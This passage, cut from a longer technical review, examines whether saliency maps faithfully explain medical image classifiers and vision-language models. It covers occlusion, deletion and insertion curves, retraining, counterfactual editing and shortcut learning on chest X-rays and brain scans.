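
which gives 0.9 for map A and −0.5 for map B. Map A is therefore the more faithful, although only map B peaks on the disease.

The two tests together have four possible outcomes:

| Does hiding the disease matter more than hiding other areas? | Does the map rank regions as hiding does? | Likely explanation of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The map's resolution or the outline |
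| Yes | No | The saliency method |
| No | Yes | The classifier |
| No | No | Both, or evidence that hiding can't isolate |

The last outcome is the hardest to interpret. If a classifier responds to something spread over the whole image, such as the type of X-ray machine, hiding any one area barely changes its output, so the measured effects are mostly noise and no map could match them.

The ranking test also has no agreed threshold. One way to judge a low correlation is to repeat the hiding with a different replacement, such as blur instead of grey. If the effects from the two replacements correlate only weakly with each other, a weak correlation with the map is little evidence against the map.

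Most studies have run only one of the tests. Jaheen ran a reliance test, filling in breast lesions with imitation tissue. Qiu ran a ranking test, in which CAM had the highest correlation for chest X-rays, at 0.223.

### An audit of vision-language models

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) applied versions of both tests to vision-language models that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether the heart is enlarged. They tested the radiology model LLaVA-RAD, the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL, and the medical model MedGemma in its original form and two fine-tuned versions. Their main saliency maps came from each model's attention weights, which set how strongly it draws on each part of the image when it processes the end of the question.

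For the ranking test, they divided each X-ray into a 16 by 16 grid (8 by 8 for Qwen3-VL), covered the patches one at a time, and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell each time. The table shows the results for PadChest X-rays on which a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding.

| Model | Rank correlation between attention and hiding effects | Share of hiding effects inside the box | Share of attention inside the box |
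|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma, some layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.137 | 0.005 | 0.066 |

In MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, attention was slightly higher on the patches that mattered less. The correlations are small, but their 95% confidence intervals all exclude zero. Other saliency methods did no better on MedGemma. When Sadanandan and Behzadan looked only at the size of the effects, the correlation was between −0.21 and −0.28 for integrated gradients and close to zero for Winsor-CAM, a method related to Grad-CAM.

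RISE, which makes its maps by hiding random parts of the image, also had a correlation of only about 0.01. This is surprising, because the reference comes from hiding parts of the image too. Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute the low correlation to the models barely responding to random masks. It may also mean that the effects of single patches are a noisy reference. Noise would pull a correlation towards zero but wouldn't make it negative.

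On VinDr-CXR, another collection of X-rays with radiologists' boxes, the correlations for the three MedGemma versions were slightly positive, between 0.053 and 0.061. Attention was a poor guide to which patches matter on both collections, but it was not consistently lower on the patches that matter.

LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation on PadChest, but this is misleading because the model gave the same answer without the X-ray in 99.1% of cases. Rank correlation ignores the size of the effects, so a map can match their order even when they are too small to change any answer. The model is at fault here, since no heat map on the X-ray can explain an answer that comes almost entirely from the question.

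Qwen3-VL had the opposite problem. On PadChest, it placed almost 20% of its attention inside the radiologist's box, the most of the five models, but only 3% of the effects of hiding parts of the image were there. A radiologist might have found its maps the most reassuring. On the CheXlocalize images, however, their highest point never fell inside the outline.

Sadanandan and Behzadan ran the reliance test on another model, CheXagent, which specialises in chest X-rays. They hid the region inside the radiologist's box, then a random region of the same size, and compared the effects on the model's preference for its answer. On PadChest the difference was 0.038, with a confidence interval that included zero. On VinDr-CXR it was 0.568 with a grey patch and 0.692 with blur. A grey patch in the lung could look like cloudy tissue, but the effect was no smaller with blur. The model therefore relied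 on the marked region in VinDr-CXR, with no measurable reliance in PadChest. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that the way radiologists drew the boxes in VinDr-CXR matched what the model had learned.

The audit couldn't run the ranking test on CheXagent, which doesn't give access to the attention weights the test needs. For MedGemma, it reports the share of the hiding effects that fell inside the box, but doesn't compare it with the share in equal areas elsewhere. A share of 0.148 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the boxes were. If they covered 15% of the image on average, effects spread evenly over the X-ray would give about the same number. The audit is therefore good evidence that these maps misrepresent the models, but not that MedGemma ignores the disease.

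### Do ordinary classifiers pass?

Sadanandan and Behzadan included two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, a DenseNet and a ResNet, with Grad-CAM maps. They conclude that these classifiers pass the same tests, so the fault must be in the vision-language models' heat maps, not the tests, but their numbers support a weaker conclusion.

On CheXlocalize, they count it as a failure that no vision-language model's map had more than 22% of its saliency inside the radiologists' outlines. But the map from one classifier they count as passing had only 20.9% inside. That map's hit rate was 37.5%, 12.5 percentage points higher than a shuffled version's. For one of the fine-tuned MedGemma versions, a map combining attention with gradients had a hit rate of 39.7%, 17.1 points higher than its shuffled version's.

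The classifiers' maps beat the shuffled maps by a statistically clear margin on every measure. MedGemma's maps often beat them too. With all layers fine-tuned, its maps beat shuffled ones on at least one measure for eight of the ten findings. The other two findings had only nine images in total.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also scored the maps by starting with a blank image, restoring the areas each map scored highest first, and recording how quickly the model's confidence returned. The DenseNet scored 0.690 with its Grad-CAM maps and 0.666 with a random order. The difference of 0.024 is statistically significant but no larger than the largest difference among the vision-language models.

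The audit doesn't give a rank correlation between maps and hiding effects for either classifier, although it describes both as passing the whole protocol. Qiu's correlation of 0.223 came from a very similar procedure, so an ordinary classifier would probably have done better than MedGemma, though the agreement would still be weak. The audit shows that attention maps fail a test of faithfulness, but it doesn't establish that Grad-CAM would pass.

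### Deletion and insertion curves

Hiding one patch at a time can miss a large finding such as an enlarged heart, which covers many patches, because a classifier can recognise it with any one of them missing. Deletion and insertion curves avoid this by hiding or restoring regions cumulatively.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, popularised both. For a deletion curve, they remove pixels in order of their score on the map, highest first, and plot the predicted probability as the image disappears. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly and the area under the curve should be small. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and a researcher removes a quarter of the image at a time:

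| Share of the image removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.575 |

Map A highlighted the pixels that mattered, and map B did not. An insertion curve starts from an empty or heavily blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area under the curve indicates a better map.

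Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on human outlines. They also used the idea to build their own saliency method. RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the classifier's average output when that pixel is visible:

$$\text{RISE}(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(I\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\big],$$

where $f$ is the classifier's output, $I$ the image, $M$ a random mask and $M(\lambda)=1$ means that the mask leaves pixel $\lambda$ visible. A method built this way has an advantage on tests that also hide parts of the image.

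The deletion and insertion curves can favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion is the better test because its first steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts from an image unlike any in the training data. When the researchers made their own method's maps on a finer grid, the deletion score improved and the insertion score got worse. A saliency method's ranking can therefore change without the method becoming more or less faithful.

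### What to put in place of a hidden region

No replacement for a hidden region is neutral. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if an oval patch of a photograph is restored on a plain background, a classifier may label it a balloon. On a chest X-ray, a black patch may look like trapped air and a grey one may look like fluid. The score then reflects both the patch and the loss of what it covers.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out pixels pushed predictions towards unrelated classes and made it harder for networks to use the parts that were still visible. Explanations from LIME, which relies on hiding parts of the image, became indistinguishable from random ones. Transformers mostly avoid this problem because they process an image as separate patches and can leave some out. In examples from *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*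 (2025), transformers still classified photographs correctly after patches were removed. A convolutional network, which needs a value for every pixel, misclassified the masked photographs as other plausible objects.

The breast MRI experiments in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* measured how much the choice of how to hide patches matters for medical scans. The researchers made deletion curves for a transformer that sorted scans into three classes, which were no lesion, benign and malignant. They hid patches by making them black, making them white, filling them with the lowest brightness in each scan, or using attention masking to remove them from the transformer's calculations. The black patches were darker than anything in the test scans, and the white patches were brighter. Lower scores are better, and the random column gives the scores for hiding patches in random order.

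| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Lowest brightness in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as a random order, so a researcher who used only black patches would have concluded that none of the maps was faithful. When attention masking was used instead, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout (which combines attention weights with gradients) both scored 0.336, compared with 0.512 for a random order.

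The scores with black patches are all close to one third, possibly because a few black patches make the network give the same three probabilities for every scan. The probabilities add up to 1, so the average over the three classes would be one third whatever the map looks like. The score would then measure how the network reacts to black patches and contain no information about the map.

The researchers stress that the ranking of the methods depends on the replacement. The top two methods did swap places, but their confidence intervals overlap in every row, so this may be due to chance. The change is clearer for HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, which was no better than random with black patches but well ahead of it with attention masking.

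Attention masking can't be used with convolutional networks, which produced most of the misplaced maps in medical studies. With these networks, researchers have to blur the hidden region, fill it with a fixed value or imitation tissue, or retrain the network on images with missing regions.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took the last of these options in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trained a new network on the edited images. The new network learns that the filled areas carry no information, so they should no longer distort its predictions. If its accuracy falls sharply, the map had identified informative pixels.

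An experiment with randomly chosen pixels shows why a network may need retraining after its images are edited. A network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images altered this way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the altered images being unlike those the first network was trained on, rather than from lost information.

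In this test, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of a map did far better. One averages the squared scores, and the other takes the variance of the scores. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores without squaring them, did worse than a single map.

Retraining can't settle whether the map or the classifier failed, because the new network may use evidence that the original ignored. Suppose the original relied only on a chest drain and a faithful map marked it. A network retrained on images without the drain might do just as well by using the trapped air, and the map would score poorly despite being faithful. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new network differs from the original and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed.

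The shape of the removed area can also reveal the label. If the maps for pneumothorax always mark the edge of the lung, the new network can learn to identify pneumothorax from the grey strip left there. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that masks filled with a fixed value contained almost as much information about the class as the masked images did, so it proposes a less conspicuous way of filling them in. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurry maps score better on both the original test and this revision. That could inflate the scores of Grad-CAM, whose maps are blurry by construction.

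### When two regions hold the same evidence

Redundancy can also make the reliance test give the wrong answer about the original classifier. Suppose the classifier's score is the larger of two signals, one from the disease and one from the drain, and both equal 1. If a researcher hides either the disease or the drain, the other keeps the score at 1, so neither region appears to matter even though the score depends entirely on the two of them.

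Shapley values split the credit between the two regions. Whichever region is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each region is added first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide credit in a similar case, where three men earned money based on the best score any of them achieved. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with the other methods tested.

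But Shapley values hide a distinction that matters here. Compare this classifier with one whose score is the smaller of the two signals, so that it needs both regions:

| | Either region is enough | Both regions are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in score when the disease is hidden | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in score when the drain is hidden | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in score when both are hidden | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the disease | 0.5 | 0.5 |
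| Shapley value of the drain | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values are the same for both classifiers, but for a patient with a pneumothorax and no drain, the classifier on the left would still give the full score and the one on the right would give 0.

With unequal signals, the methods disagree about how much the disease matters. If the disease signal is $a$, the drain signal is $b$ and $a\ge b$, then hiding the disease lowers the larger-of-two score by $a-b$ and hiding the drain lowers it by nothing. The Shapley values are

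$$\phi_{\text{disease}}=\tfrac12\big[a+(a-b)\big]=a-\tfrac b2,\qquad \phi_{\text{drain}}=\tfrac b2 .$$

For signals of 1 and 0.8, hiding each one in turn lowers the score by 0.2 and 0, while their Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.4. A SHAP map could therefore disagree with the hiding effects without being wrong, because the two measure different things. *MinShap* (2026) makes the same point more generally, noting that a feature that adds no information once the others are known can still have a positive Shapley value. Conversely, some regions become decisive only in combination, as *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes.

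One remedy is to test whether a region is sufficient as well as whether it is necessary. A region is sufficient if the classifier makes the same prediction when everything else is hidden, and necessary if the prediction changes when only that region is hidden. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) uses similar definitions. In the larger-of-two example, the disease is sufficient but not necessary. The experiments on chest X-rays with and without the lungs combined both kinds of test.

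Another remedy is to hide regions in pairs, but a grid of 256 patches has 32,640 pairs, and redundant evidence may lie in more than two places. It is more practical to choose one feature the classifier may be relying on, such as a drain, and compare the results of hiding the disease alone and hiding both.

### Editing the disease out of the image

A generative model trained on X-rays can remove a diseased area more naturally, by replacing it with plausible healthy tissue. It can also add a disease to a healthy chest. The edited image is much like those the classifier was trained on, so a change in the classifier's output is easier to attribute to the disease.

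Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, used this approach to separate pneumothorax from chest drains. Only 1% of the X-rays in their dataset showed a drain without a pneumothorax, and the test set contained 16 of them. They therefore took X-rays that showed both and edited out the pneumothorax, using one mask to mark the area to change and another to keep the drain unchanged. This produced 628 images with a drain and no pneumothorax.

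They did the same for COVID-19, removing signs of the disease from X-rays but keeping the hospital's markers. The suspect COVID-19 classifier was trained on positive X-rays that came from different sources than the negative ones, as in the study by DeGrave and colleagues. For each disease, they also trained a second classifier that they expected to rely less on the shortcut.

| Classifier | Accuracy on real X-rays | Accuracy on edited X-rays |
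|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, suspect | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, comparison | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| COVID-19, suspect | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, comparison | 74.4% | 76.0% |

The suspect pneumothorax classifier still reported the disease in about 82% of the edited images. Bad editing is unlikely to be the reason. If the software had left much of the pneumothorax behind, or added marks that looked like one, the comparison classifier should also have raised many false alarms, but it did so in only 18% of the images. The comparison isn't perfect, because the comparison classifier was trained on a different dataset and was also trained to outline the pneumothorax and the drain.

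These results show that a drain, or something that accompanies it, was enough for the suspect classifier to report a pneumothorax. They don't show that the classifier ignored the trapped air, because a classifier that takes the larger of the two signals would behave the same way. Removing the drain and leaving the air would distinguish these possibilities.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image edits can measure a classifier's reliance on a feature when researchers control that reliance. The researchers trained ten classifiers to detect pleural effusion, each on data with a stronger link between effusion and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body. They then edited test images to look as though that direction had been reversed. The edits reversed 11% of predictions from the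 classifier trained with no link and 47% from the one trained with the strongest link. AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers and was little indication of this difference.

The steady rise is good evidence that the effect of the edits depends on how much the classifier relies on the shortcut. The direction of an X-ray affects the whole image, so a researcher couldn't hide this shortcut by covering one region with a patch.

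The two studies can show that a classifier is at fault, but not whether a saliency map would have revealed it, because neither study compared maps with the effects of the edits. A ranking test with realistic edits would need software that can replace the parts of an image with healthy versions, one at a time.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) connected maps and interventions more directly in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, though with masks instead of edits. They adapted the earlier method of comparing a suspect classifier's maps with those of two reference networks, using it on individual images instead of a whole test set to separate regions linked to the task from regions linked to a shortcut. Masking the task regions lowered accuracy substantially across five datasets, including CheXpert. This suggests that the maps contained real information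 about the classifiers, though the usual doubts about masked images apply.

### When the editor changes too much

An image-editing model learns from the same kind of data as the classifier, so it can learn the same shortcuts. Pérez-García and colleagues found that an earlier editing method, when used to remove a pneumothorax, also removed the drain. A classifier that relied only on the drain would have changed its prediction after this edit and appeared to rely on the disease. They used a mask for the drain to address this problem, but masks work only for shortcuts that researchers know about and can outline.

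Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) ran into a similar problem in *RoentMod* when adding diseases to normal X-rays. They tested four existing models and found that adding one disease raised the predictions for others. For example, adding a lung mass raised the predictions of one large model, Ark+, for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. They interpret this as shortcut learning, in which any sign of disease raises the model's predictions for other diseases.

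Two radiology readers had checked 800 of the edited images between them. They judged 93% realistic, and for the six diseases kept in the main experiments, they found the requested disease in 89% to 99%. But an unrequested enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images with added pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) and in 35% to 50% of those with other added diseases. A model that predicted an enlarged heart for these images may have been right. The higher predictions for hernia are harder to explain this way, because the readers rarely saw unrequested conditions that were medically unrelated to the requested disease. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the realism score may be too high, because the readers saw no real X-rays for comparison.

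Xing and colleagues' editing software makes errors. They checked its edits with separate classifiers. After the software changed the direction of the X-ray, the classifier detected the original effusion status in only 72.6% of the images. After it tried to add or remove a medical device, the classifier detected the intended change in 72.9%. The classifiers make mistakes too, so these figures don't measure the software's errors alone. Still, some of the predictions that reversed without any link in the training data may have reversed because the edit changed the effusion. And if a prediction stays the same after an edit meant to remove a device, the device may still be in the image.

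Other work confirms that this weakness is general. In *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), editing a finding on chest X-rays with a standard method also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex, and the paper proposes a way to reduce this. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) calls unintended changes to unrelated features a critical problem for the field.

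Kelly and colleagues object to generative editing because it uses one model that nobody fully understands to explain another. Instead, they change a small patch of a scan, moving its pixel values towards those that led the same classifier to detect disease in a similar scan. On brain MRI, this reversed 85% of "healthy" predictions while keeping the scans close to the originals by a standard measure of visual similarity. A diffusion model, the kind of generator most recent editing methods use, also reversed predictions but changed the scans much more. Another generator produced edited scans that looked very similar to one another and unlike the originals.

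Kelly and colleagues' method avoids the editor's biases but gives up realism. They accept this because they want to find out what changes the classifier's prediction, not what a tumour would look like. If a small unnatural patch reverses a prediction, the classifier is fragile at that spot, but it may still not rely on tumours or on anything else that appears in real scans.

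## Do the maps improve when a classifier is trained to use the diseased region?

Training a classifier to use a marked region usually moves its saliency maps towards that region. On medical images, however, better maps haven't reliably come with better performance on new data. If a map misses the disease because the classifier relies on a shortcut, steering the classifier away from the shortcut should both correct the map and improve performance at hospitals where the shortcut is absent. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether the two improvements occur together.

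### How to steer a classifier

Viviano and colleagues compared five training methods that need masks only during training. Each mask marks the part of a training image that contains the relevant evidence.

Two of the methods, Right for the Right Reasons and GradMask, penalise the gradient outside the mask. If $R$ is the marked region and $x_i$ is a pixel, the loss becomes roughly

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_{i\notin R}\left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_i}\right)^2,$$

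where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In Right for the Right Reasons, $G$ is the sum of the log probabilities of the two classes. GradMask uses the difference between the two class scores.

ActDiff makes a copy of each image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and penalises the distance between the network's internal representations of the original and the copy. Adversarial training has the same aim but uses a second network, which learns to tell the two representations apart while the classifier learns to make them indistinguishable. In masked training, the classifier is trained only on the shuffled copies and then tested on complete images.

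### Counting crosses

Viviano and colleagues began with artificial images in which the network had to tell one cross from two. The crosses could appear anywhere. In the training images, a box always appeared in the bottom left corner when there was one cross and in the bottom right corner when there were two. The test images had the corners swapped, so a network that relied only on the box would have an AUROC of 0.

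Ordinary training produced this result. Networks trained with masked images, ActDiff or the adversarial method learned to count the crosses. GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons were unstable and less successful, but they stopped the networks from depending on the box. The maps moved away from the box with every method except masked training. Across training runs, the networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses also had higher AUROCs.

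After masked training, the maps still marked the box, although it never appeared in these networks' training images and didn't cause errors in the test. Anyone who judged the networks by their maps would have rejected classifiers that worked.

### Two tasks with chest X-rays

The first medical task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from PadChest and ChestX-ray14. Of the patients with an enlarged heart, 90% came from PadChest in the training images but only 10% in the test images. A classifier that recognised only the source of the X-ray would have an AUROC of 0.9 on images like the training ones and 0.1 on the test images. The mask was a circle that cut off the edges of the image, where the two collections visibly differ, so a map could score well without finding the heart.

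The other task was to detect pneumonia. In the training images, the disease was linked to the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, and this link was again reversed in the test images. The masks were boxes that radiologists drew around the pneumonia.

The table gives averages over ten training runs, with the IoU calculated from integrated gradients.

| Training method | AUROC, hospital task | IoU, hospital task | AUROC, direction task | IoU, direction task |
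|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On the hospital task, ActDiff and GradMask improved the AUROC and the maps. But masked training had the highest AUROC and barely changed the maps. The gains in AUROC were also small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviation 0.05 for ordinary training and 0.09 for masked training). On the direction task, ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the IoU fell.

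Viviano and colleagues found no evidence that better performance went with better maps on the medical tasks. They now doubt that saliency maps can show whether a model has learned something that won't generalise. Maps could also improve when there was no shortcut to remove. In a version of the hospital task without one, GradMask raised the IoU from 0.42 to 0.48, while the AUROC rose only from 0.93 to 0.94.

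The direction task is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because its IoU scores could not vary much. Each map kept as many pixels as the radiologist's boxes contained. If the boxes covered 10% of the image, a map of random pixels would overlap them on about 1% of the image and the two together would cover 19%, giving an IoU of about 0.05. With no link to exploit, ordinary training reached an AUROC of 0.76 but an IoU of only 0.10.

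The ActDiff penalty also probably didn't cause the large gain in AUROC. When Viviano and colleagues searched a wider range of settings, they ended up with a penalty weight of about $10^{-12}$ and an AUROC of 0.71. A weight that small should have almost no effect, although they suggest that it has a strong one when the masks are small. The gain more likely came from another difference in training, such as the learning rate, which was nearly 600 times lower than in ordinary training. If the penalty didn't redirect the classifier to the diseased region, there was no reason for the maps to improve.

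Viviano and colleagues chose the settings using validation images in which the link was reversed, as in the test. When the validation images instead had the same link as the training images, the best AUROC on the direction task was 0.43, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. On the hospital task, masked training and GradMask still helped, with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.74 against 0.64. A hospital that tunes such a method only on its own images may therefore not notice that the shortcut remains.

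### Did the maps misreport the classifiers?

One explanation for the mismatch between maps and performance is that the maps did not reflect what the networks used. Some networks ignored the box even though their maps marked it, which supports this explanation. Integrated gradients can give a conspicuous object a high score even if it has little effect on the prediction.

But a fault in integrated gradients can't explain everything, because map quality was also only weakly related to AUROC when Viviano and colleagues used the plain gradient or occlusion. Occlusion measures real changes in the output, although the researchers hid each cell by setting its pixels to zero, which could have distorted the networks' predictions.

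### Better maps with the same shortcut

A penalty may also change the maps without changing what the classifier relies on. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained networks to detect 14 abnormalities on VinDr-CXR X-rays. They penalised each Grad-CAM map by the fraction of its brightest part that lay outside the radiologists' boxes for that abnormality. For one convolutional network, the share of the whole map inside the boxes rose from 0.140 to 0.625. The weakest penalty they tried produced most of this increase.

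The network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose only from 0.690 to 0.692. The classifier may have relied on the disease all along and had misleading maps, or it may still rely on shortcuts that its maps no longer show. Faruqui and Dubey used the same kind of map for training and scoring, and they caution that the improvement in the maps doesn't establish that they are faithful.

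A network could avoid a penalty on Grad-CAM and still rely on a shortcut. Each cell in the last layer can draw on a wide area of the X-ray, so the network can pass information about a hospital's marker to a cell over the lung. The map then highlights the lung and the penalty disappears, but the prediction still depends on the marker.

In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) tested whether penalties change what a network relies on. They added geometric shapes to the background of training images and linked the shapes to the classes. They then tested the networks on images with the same link and on images where the shapes pointed to the wrong class. The table gives F1 scores for COVID-19 X-rays and for photographs of three dog breeds.

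| Map used in training | X-rays, same link | X-rays, misleading shapes | Dogs, same link | Dogs, misleading shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.775 | 0.195 | 0.926 | 0.071 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.410 | 0.219 | 0.935 | 0.100 |
| Gradient (Right for the Right Reasons) | 0.464 | 0.426 | 0.851 | 0.299 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.548 | 0.548 |

Training with Grad-CAM maps left the dog classifier almost as dependent on the shapes as ordinary training did. Penalising the gradient reduced the dependence, and penalising layer-wise relevance propagation removed it. Some versions of that method produce maps that depend little on the network's last layers, but the method traces the score back to individual pixels, which probably makes it harder for a network to lower the penalty by moving information between cells.

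The same approach helped without planted shapes. Bassi and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from mixed sources, with lung masks, and tested them on X-rays from elsewhere. Penalising the relevance that layer-wise relevance propagation assigned outside the lungs raised the AUROC from 0.808 to 0.952 for COVID-19 and from 0.576 to 0.809 for tuberculosis. On tuberculosis X-rays from the training sources, this network's F1 score was slightly lower than the ordinary network's, as one would expect if it had stopped relying on a shortcut.

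Bassi and colleagues also report that the areas that influenced the network correlated with lesions marked by a radiologist who hadn't seen the maps. Steering the classifier in their study therefore gave both better performance at new sites and sensible maps. But the masks marked the lungs as a whole, so the training didn't teach the network where in the lungs the disease was.

Other researchers report that steering makes classifiers more accurate, though they didn't test the classifiers at new hospitals. In *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (2026), which used one to five examples per class, accuracy on chest X-rays reached 73% with experts' markings and at most 56% without. *Learning To Focus* (Hossain, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on eight medical datasets with a milder penalty, which applies only when the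 average saliency outside the relevant anatomy exceeds the average inside. Its test on unfamiliar images used X-rays with added blur, noise or changes in brightness and contrast. Higher accuracy on such images can't establish that the classifier has stopped using a shortcut, because a hospital's marker may still predict the label in them.

Mask quality probably matters too. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) argues that good masks improve performance on unfamiliar data and poor ones make it worse, which is a concern when radiologists' boxes are rough.

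### More hits on brain tumours

Akter and colleagues improved the maps without showing the network where the tumours were. They trained it so that the Grad-CAM map of a cropped or flipped brain scan would match the original scan's map after the same crop or flip. They compared it with an ordinary network on the same five patient splits.

| | Ordinary training | Training for consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
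| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Hit rate | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of saliency inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Score for removing whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumours, but of the three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The measures also conflicted for single tumour types. For meningiomas, the deletion score improved from 0.69 to 0.41 while the insertion score worsened from 0.96 to 0.90. Akter and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat better localisation as evidence of greater faithfulness.

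The faithfulness scores can't show that the maps stayed equally faithful, either, because they come from two different classifiers, and one may be easier to disturb than the other. The differences were also small compared with the variation between groups of patients, and all the networks used the same random seed.

The higher hit rate also doesn't show that the network relied more on the tumour. A map can stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped and still mark a shortcut. One possible shortcut in this dataset is the anatomy around the tumour, which can reveal the tumour's type.

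### Shortcuts without a location

The shortcut may also have no specific location, so steering the classifier towards the disease can't remove it. Viviano and colleagues suggest this as a reason for their results. The direction of an X-ray changes the apparent size and shape of the whole chest, and a scanner can leave its own texture or contrast across the entire image. Both effects remain visible inside a box around the disease.

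Suppose one hospital's machine adds 2 to the brightness of every pixel, disease adds 1 inside the marked region, and a classifier uses only the average brightness inside that region. The classifier's map has an IoU of 1, and its gradient is zero outside the region, so a gradient penalty does not change it.

| Patient | Score at the hospital with the brighter machine | Score at the other hospital |
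|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 3 | 1 |
| Healthy | 2 | 0 |

The AUROC is 0.99 when 90% of the diseased patients and 10% of the healthy ones come from the hospital with the brighter machine, but 0.19 when those proportions are reversed. The map is faithful and marks exactly the right pixels, but the classifier fails because it uses the wrong property of them.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues studied a real cue that is hard to locate in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). They trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally can't see in an X-ray. The networks reached an AUROC of at least 0.91 on chest X-rays, including those from other hospitals. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUROC of only 0.55, and predicting it from the diagnoses alone gave at most 0.61.

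Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the part of the image that contained the information. They divided each X-ray into nine blocks and found that removing any one made little difference. In most cases, a single block was nearly as good as the whole image, although some blocks contained little information. The networks still worked when filtering had removed so much structure that radiologists couldn't tell the image was an X-ray.

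Hiding the areas marked by saliency maps lowered the AUROC, but never below 0.67. The maps may therefore have marked some useful areas, but Gichoya and colleagues found no region that consistently informed the predictions and described the saliency mapping as "non-contributory". When almost any ninth of an image is enough for the prediction, even faithful maps of two equally accurate networks could differ.

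Some cues of this kind are more localised. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that networks could predict race from heart MRI scans even after the researchers removed the heart from the images, but were less accurate when the scans were cropped tightly around it. Grad-CAM mostly highlighted fat under the skin and image artefacts. Both the experiment and the maps therefore placed the cue mainly outside the heart.

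Neither study of race prediction shows that a network trained to detect disease relies on race.

### Comparing the maps of different classifiers

Achara and colleagues designed OSCAR to find shortcuts that people can't see, and it needs no expert's outline. They used it to compare a suspect classifier's maps with those of a balanced reference network and a network that predicts sex.

The main measure is a partial correlation. It asks how far the suspect's ranking resembles the sex network's ranking once their shared resemblance to the reference is removed. If $r_{ts}$ is the correlation between the suspect and sex networks, $r_{tb}$ between the suspect and the reference, and $r_{sb}$ between the sex network and the reference, then

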